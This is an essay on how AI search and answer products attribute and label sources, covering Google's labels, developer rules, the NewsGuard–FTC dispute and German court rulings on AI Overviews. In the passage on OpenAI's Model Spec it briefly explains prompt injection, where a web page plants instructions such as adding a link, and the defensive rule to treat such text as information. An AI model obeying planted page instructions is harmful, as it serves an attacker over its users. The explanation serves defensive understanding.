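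Attribution can also go wrong when an answer names or describes someone. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that this person was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when the Belgian broadcaster's articles came almost entirely from news agencies. To avoid these errors, a system has to identify who originally made the claim and what interest they have in it, not just the name of the website.

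Leaving out attribution can make an argument look like a fact. Copilot explained President Trump's tariffs by repeating the White House's account without attribution, although several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would have avoided the false impression that the matter was settled.

Yezza and colleagues classify satire as the wrong category of source for a factual claim. In one of their examples, Perplexity cited the Dutch site De Speld in an answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without disclosing that the site is satirical. Another Perplexity answer drew on a satirical column to say that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. Labelling the column as satire would have made the answer more honest, but it would still have lacked evidence for the claim.

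The toolkit comes from broadcasters, who have an interest in receiving proper credit, and its examples are from mid-2025. It also leaves some hard decisions open, such as whether a publisher has adequate editorial control, which is "inherently a question of judgement".

### Google's labels in 2026

In May 2026, Google added community names to links to discussions. It also added previews of forum discussions, social media posts and other first-hand accounts, some with the creator's name or handle (Budaraju, 6 May 2026). Someone who wants to photograph the northern lights might see quotations about exposure times from a photography forum. These quotations keep the personal voice that Reddit Answers mostly removes.

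The heading above them can undo some of that benefit. In Google's sample screenshot, quotations from forums, WordPress blogs and Reddit appeared under the heading "Expert Advice", according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. Google says the heading varies with the query and response, and MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* gives "Community Perspectives" as an alternative. Members of a photography forum may well be experts, but "Expert Advice" doesn't show whether anyone has checked their expertise. "Community Perspectives" is the safer default because it describes the genre without implying expertise.

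Other labels reflect the user's own choices. Links to a news site the user pays for can carry the label "Subscribed". Later in May, Google extended its "Preferred" label to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reports that people had already chosen more than 345,000 different sources, and that any website with fresh content is eligible.

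A "Preferred" label shows that the user likes a site, not that the site is reliable. Links to a partisan site that imitates a local newspaper could carry the label too, if a voter had chosen that site. Google found that people were twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. The extra clicks help publishers and may lead to more checking, but they don't show that readers became better at spotting wrong answers.

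The "Highly Cited" label is meant to help readers find original reporting by marking articles that many stories from other publishers have cited. Google introduced it in 2022 for news results on phones and extended it to more links in May 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the extension covers ordinary search results, not AI answers specifically.

Google is also marking articles that explicitly refer to a highly cited source. This label comes closer to disclosing provenance than any of Google's other labels. If five articles about a school board meeting all carry the mark, readers can see that they may share one origin. A similar mark would help in AI answers.

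### ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Copilot

The other large products depend mainly on links. Anthropic advises users to review the sources Claude cites, because they may contain important context that the answer leaves out. It also warns that the quality of Claude's answers depends on those sources. The advice is sound, but few people open citations, so it can't replace a warning in the answer.

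More links don't necessarily mean more disclosure. In the tests behind the BBC and EBU toolkit, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses after an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar, but the answer referred to only three of them. Copilot made several claims about Orbán's leadership without any source. In both cases, a reader couldn't easily have told what evidence supported a given sentence.

For some uses, companies now choose the collection of documents in advance, so the model doesn't have to judge every page on the web. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare versions of its models for developers. The models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Filtering by collection is less hidden than dropping single pages, as long as the developer tells users which collection the answers come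 from.

### What developers tell their models

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs its models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources. Where views differ, the models should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its products do not yet fully follow the document.

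One of its rules, on "untrusted data", tells models to treat any instructions inside a web page as information, not as commands. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model in a page, such as telling it to add a link to its answer. Despite its name, the rule offers no protection against false claims like the one on Germain's page about the hot-dog contest, which needed no such instructions.

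The rules on uncertainty are more relevant. OpenAI wants its models to express doubt whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It wants them to use ordinary phrases such as "If my sources are correct" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks. These rules have the lowest level of authority in the document, so context can override them without an explicit instruction.

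In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer refers to "reports suggesting" a reason and adds that neither company has officially confirmed it. But "reports suggesting", like "reportedly" in the answer about Cwmbran's roundabouts, doesn't identify whose reports they are.

In another example, the answer does name its sources. When a user asks for Paraguay's population, the approved answer gives 6,972,807 and attributes it to the website Worldometer, which used United Nations data. OpenAI rejects an answer of 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, as probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and a population would hardly grow that much in about two years, so the sources probably disagree for some other reason, such as the difference between a census count and an estimate. Giving both figures with their origins would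 have let the reader see the conflict.

The document also shows how a misleading source can arise. A user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the approved response supplies an unemployment figure "according to the Ministry of Finance". The figure is harmless in the article, where readers expect jokes. But if an answer engine later retrieved only that sentence, even careful in-text attribution would credit the ministry with a number it never published.

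OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That matters when someone asks when Cape Breton's new time zone takes effect, because the question assumes the satirical claim is true.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, addresses unreliable pages more directly. It classes search results as "conversational inputs", along with documents and the output of software tools, and says Claude should use good judgement about them. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, for example, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". As under OpenAI's rules, Claude should treat instructions inside these inputs as information, not commands.

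That passage covers how far Claude should believe a page, but not what Claude should tell the user about it. A model could follow it by silently ignoring a doubtful forum post, giving the post less weight, or identifying it in the answer. The reader would learn something about the source only in the last case.

Style rules can also limit how much a model discloses. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the standing instructions that Claude received in its consumer apps from September. They tell it to keep caveats brief and devote most of the response to the main answer. A phrase such as "one forum user reports" fits within that limit, but a full account of the evidence probably has to wait until the user asks for it.

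## Should every source be labelled, and who should decide?

A short answer has little room to describe its sources, so someone has to decide which to label. The simplest policy is to label them all, with either a genre, such as "satire" or "forum post", or a reliability rating. Genre labels are more practical, because a system can try to classify any page it retrieves, while raters have never assessed most websites.

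### The case for labelling every source

Few people who read an AI answer open the pages behind it, so most can't judge the sources for themselves. Because the answer engine has already retrieved those pages, having it state their genre takes far less work than having millions of readers look it up.

An answer engine has to choose between sources. If it retrieves ten pages, states one page's claim as fact and leaves out another's, it has treated the first page as good enough to rely on. Supporters of universal labelling can argue that a label only makes that judgement public. This argument works better for genre labels than for reliability ratings. Wan and colleagues found that models favoured text that closely matched the question, so a system may have used a page without estimating its reliability, in which case a rating would be a new judgement.

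A universal rule is also harder to abuse. A company that labels only the sources it considers doubtful can single out outlets it dislikes. If every source gets a label, outsiders can compare how the company treats similar outlets.

### Four alternatives and three test cases

A company has at least four alternatives to labelling every source. It could label a source only when the source's status would change how a reader interprets the claim, leave out weak sources, describe the strength of the evidence without giving ratings, or let users choose which sources the system may use.

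Three cases bring out the differences. Suppose someone asks when Cape Breton's new time zone begins, and the search returns The Beaverton's satirical article.

Suppose someone asks why their dishwasher leaks. The best evidence is a forum post with a repairer's photographs of a cracked hinge, and eleven owners of the same model report the same crack. The manufacturer doesn't mention the fault on its website.

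Suppose someone asks who won a town's road repair contract. A website run by the mayor's opponents correctly reports that the mayor's brother won it, and links to the council's register of contracts.

| Policy | Satirical article | Forum post | Partisan website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every source | "Satire" warns readers who notice it | "Forum post" is accurate but undersells the evidence | "Partisan" is accurate but may make readers doubt a true fact |
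| Label only when it matters | The answer identifies the joke | The answer says the evidence comes from a repairer and owners | No label, because the register confirms the fact |
| Leave out weak sources | The joke disappears, but the user doesn't learn it was one | The user loses the best evidence | The user may never learn who won |
| Describe the evidence | "The only source for the time zone is a satirical article" | "Eleven owners report the crack that a repairer photographed" | "The council's register lists the mayor's brother" |
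| Let users choose | Helps only users who already know the site is satirical | Works if the user allows forums | The mayor's supporters may have blocked the site |

Describing the evidence is the best option in all three cases, but it takes the most work. The system has to open the register, read the whole forum thread and compare what it finds. If it miscounts the owners, readers can't easily tell.

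Labelling sources only when it matters also works well if the system can predict what would matter to a reader. It fails when the system doesn't recognise a joke, because the reader then gets no warning. But universal labelling can be even worse then, because the joke would carry a label such as "news". The label "local news site" would have accurately described Black's website, and it would have made his prank about the Cwmbran roundabouts more believable.

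Letting users choose their sources suits people who know what they need, such as a nurse who wants only clinical guidelines. Einarsson and colleagues mention this as a lighter alternative to having the provider decide which sources are trustworthy. But it does little for people who have already taken a joke as fact, and it lets voters exclude true reports that embarrass their own side.

### Practical objections

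Labelling every source can clutter an answer. Some models cite about a dozen pages per answer, and only one of those labels might matter. A company could group the labels in a single line, such as "nine official pages, three news reports and one satirical site", but readers wouldn't know which sentence relied on the satire. A better compromise is to describe the unusual source in the sentence that relies on it and show the routine labels when someone hovers over a link. Every source would still have a label, though most readers would see only the important ones.

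If a company labels only some sources, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest, as experiments on news headlines suggest. Labelling every source avoids this only if the company also marks sources that nobody has assessed. With reliability ratings, that mark would be very common, because so many of the sites that answer engines cite have no rating. Readers who kept seeing "not assessed" might learn to ignore it, or might distrust small sites that have done nothing wrong.

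Even labelling that is 99% accurate would produce many errors at the scale of the largest products. More than a billion people use AI Overviews. If each of them saw one answer a day with six labels, they would see more than 60 million wrong labels a day in total.

Defenders of labels can argue that a system without them makes similar mistakes out of sight, while a visible label at least lets publishers report the error. But readers see the wrong label too, so it can damage a publisher's reputation in a way that a hidden mistake doesn't. If a newspaper's true story about an escaped zoo animal is labelled "satire", readers may conclude that the newspaper invents its news. A company that labels sources therefore needs a quick way for publishers to challenge the label.

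Publishers will also imitate whatever earns a good label, much as the Kalamazoo Beacon marked its pages as news. Some criteria, such as named authors with published biographies, have become easier to fake, as the invented Texas energy company's executives show. A longer record, such as years of publication or citations from independent outlets, is harder to forge. But an honest local newspaper founded two months ago has no such record either.

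### Who decides which outlets are heard?

Some critics would object even to accurate labels, because labels give a company power over publishers. Einarsson and colleagues note that scrutiny of sources can become editorial control, so they are cautious about restricting sources. They also warn that the choice of sources matters more in a small country, where a few outlets or outsiders can more easily dominate a fragile press.

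Even without labels, an answer engine already has much of this power because it decides which publishers to cite. Regulators have begun to treat such choices as a public concern. The UK's competition regulator imposed a fair ranking requirement on Google's search service on 17 June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. Labels would make some of Google's choices easier to examine, but they would also add a public judgement of each outlet.

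A company could leave judging a source's reliability to an outside rater, as Microsoft does when it shows students NewsGuard's ratings. The rater may then be drawn into disputes itself. NewsGuard has been in one since 2025 with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

### The dispute between NewsGuard and the FTC

According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, in late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He also said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications.

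NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

The FTC denies retaliating. It describes its inquiry as an antitrust investigation into collusion in digital advertising and says NewsGuard mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

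The dispute is largely about whether advertising agencies may use the ratings. The FTC approved the merger of two agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that NewsGuard says effectively bars Omnicom from using its services. The advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis accepted similar terms in April 2026. They may not direct advertisers' money based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

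On 16 April the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying the settlement had made it unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had worsened the harm by cutting the company off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to grant a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. An appeals panel in Washington questioned the company's lawyer about that harm on 6 October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears undecided as of early December 2026.

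Friedrich's decision was based on the question of harm, so it doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated or whether the ratings are biased. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, has had more success against the agency. In October 2025 an appeals court upheld an injunction protecting it from an FTC investigation (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

The settlements bind advertising agencies, not AI companies, but they show that a government agency may treat the use of reliability ratings as viewpoint discrimination. An answer engine that depended on a single rater would be vulnerable to the same pressure.

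### Are reliability ratings politically biased?

A lower average score for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias, because those outlets might be less accurate. If they are, equal averages wouldn't be a sign of fairness either. One way to separate bias from accuracy is to compare experts' ratings with those of people who have different politics.

In 2019, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites and gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight. The combined ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the list ranged from mainstream outlets to fake news sites, and almost any careful rater would put those in roughly the same order. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how fact-checkers treat two respectable outlets with opposite politics.

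In 2024 Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when only Republicans had judged the sites' quality. This suggests that liberal raters alone don't explain the political gap in such data, but it doesn't show that any particular outlet was scored fairly.

The ratings that Lin and colleagues compared mostly agreed, but raters who share a bias would agree too. Not all of the raters' disagreements concern conservative sites, since two sets of raters gave very different scores to Common Dreams, a progressive site.

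An answer engine could avoid some of the argument by reporting specific findings instead of scores. Readers and the site's publisher can check a claim such as "This site doesn't disclose its owner." An overall score of 55 out of 100 also depends on how much weight the rater gives each failing.

### Does naming the source protect the company?

Attribution helps readers, but a company might also hope to use it to shift responsibility for a false claim to the source. A regional court in Munich rejected a version of that defence on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

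The case concerned a German publishing group with an online shop. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

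Google argued that users could see from the links that the claims came from other websites, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement with more research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

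Google also pointed to complaints on review sites. The court held that reviews by unknown users weren't enough to show the claims were true, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them at all.

More careful wording might have helped with those complaints. The judges stressed that the overview had reworded the material in a form that didn't appear in the reviews. A sentence such as "two anonymous reviewers say the shop demanded payment after they had paid" makes a narrower claim, which the reviews could support. But the court's order forbids Google from spreading the accusations as well as making them, so attribution may not be a complete defence. Attribution couldn't have justified the supposed connection with the other companies, because none of the cited pages mentioned it.

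The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the judges rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries in search results. They reasoned that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. The cases fall under different areas of law, so the rulings don't directly conflict. But the two courts made opposite assumptions about how ordinary readers understand an AI summary, and researchers could test those assumptions.

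Other German courts have leaned towards holding companies responsible. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees them as converging with the Munich court's position, though he doesn't discuss the Berlin case. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could give a more authoritative answer.

In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, a person who repeats a libel is generally responsible for it even if they name whoever said it first. Fair reports of court proceedings are one exception. Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI.

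In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over false sexual assault accusations that he says its Bard chatbot produced. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has also sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely identified him as a sex offender. The account of the case in the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* is labelled "AI generated".

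Labels could create legal risks too. A company that labels a publisher "unreliable" is making its own statement about that publisher's business. When the Munich judges weighed Google's right to free expression, they gave less weight to an opinion produced by an algorithm because it didn't express anyone's conviction. If other courts follow them, a rating generated by software might be harder to defend than one written by a journalist. A label like "forum post" should be much safer, since anyone can verify it.

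### Attribution rules in the UK and the EU

The UK now regulates attribution in Google's AI search. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). According to the British Copyright Council's summary, Google must also credit publishers clearly and link to them prominently when its AI features use their content.

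The CMA uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule isn't limited to newspapers. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer controls for individual pages, according to the CMA (2026).

These rules should make sources easier to see, but a clearly named source can still mislead. ResFrac's name would do so beside the advice to eat rocks. If many reputable newspapers used the controls to withdraw their articles from AI answers, the answers might also rely more on sites that want to be quoted, such as company blogs and campaign sites.

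A new EU Code of Practice covers transparency about AI-generated content. Grünecker notes that it isn't binding and doesn't treat AI companies as having authored everything their models produce. A notice that an answer is AI-generated doesn't replace describing its sources, because the same notice applies whether the answer is based on a ministry's report or a joke.

The EU's AI Act did not help the publishers in Munich. The court found that the parts of the Act already in force gave them only the right to complain to a regulator, in addition to their rights under other laws.

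### Disagreements of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. Experiments could test whether labels help people reject false claims without rejecting true ones, and whether people who choose their own sources end up less well informed. Audits could measure how often labels are wrong and whether the mistakes affect one political side more than the other.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Suppose a satire filter removes twelve true pages for every joke it catches. A hospital might accept that loss in a tool for patients, while a journalist looking for strange but true stories would not. Marking new websites as "not assessed" might make readers' judgments more accurate on average but be unfair to an honest newspaper in its first year. Someone may also object to any company with a billion users grading the press, however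 accurate its grades are.

The NewsGuard dispute involves both kinds of disagreement. People disagree about whether NewsGuard's ratings favour left-leaning outlets, which is a question of fact. They also disagree about whether advertising agencies should be free to act on such ratings without being asked. This is mainly a question about liberty and market power, and proof that the ratings were fair wouldn't fully answer it.

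When an answer engine labels the site that reported the road contract "partisan", that one word also combines a fact about who runs the site with a suggestion that readers should trust it less. The engine could instead write "run by opponents of the mayor", which gives readers the fact and lets them decide how much it matters.
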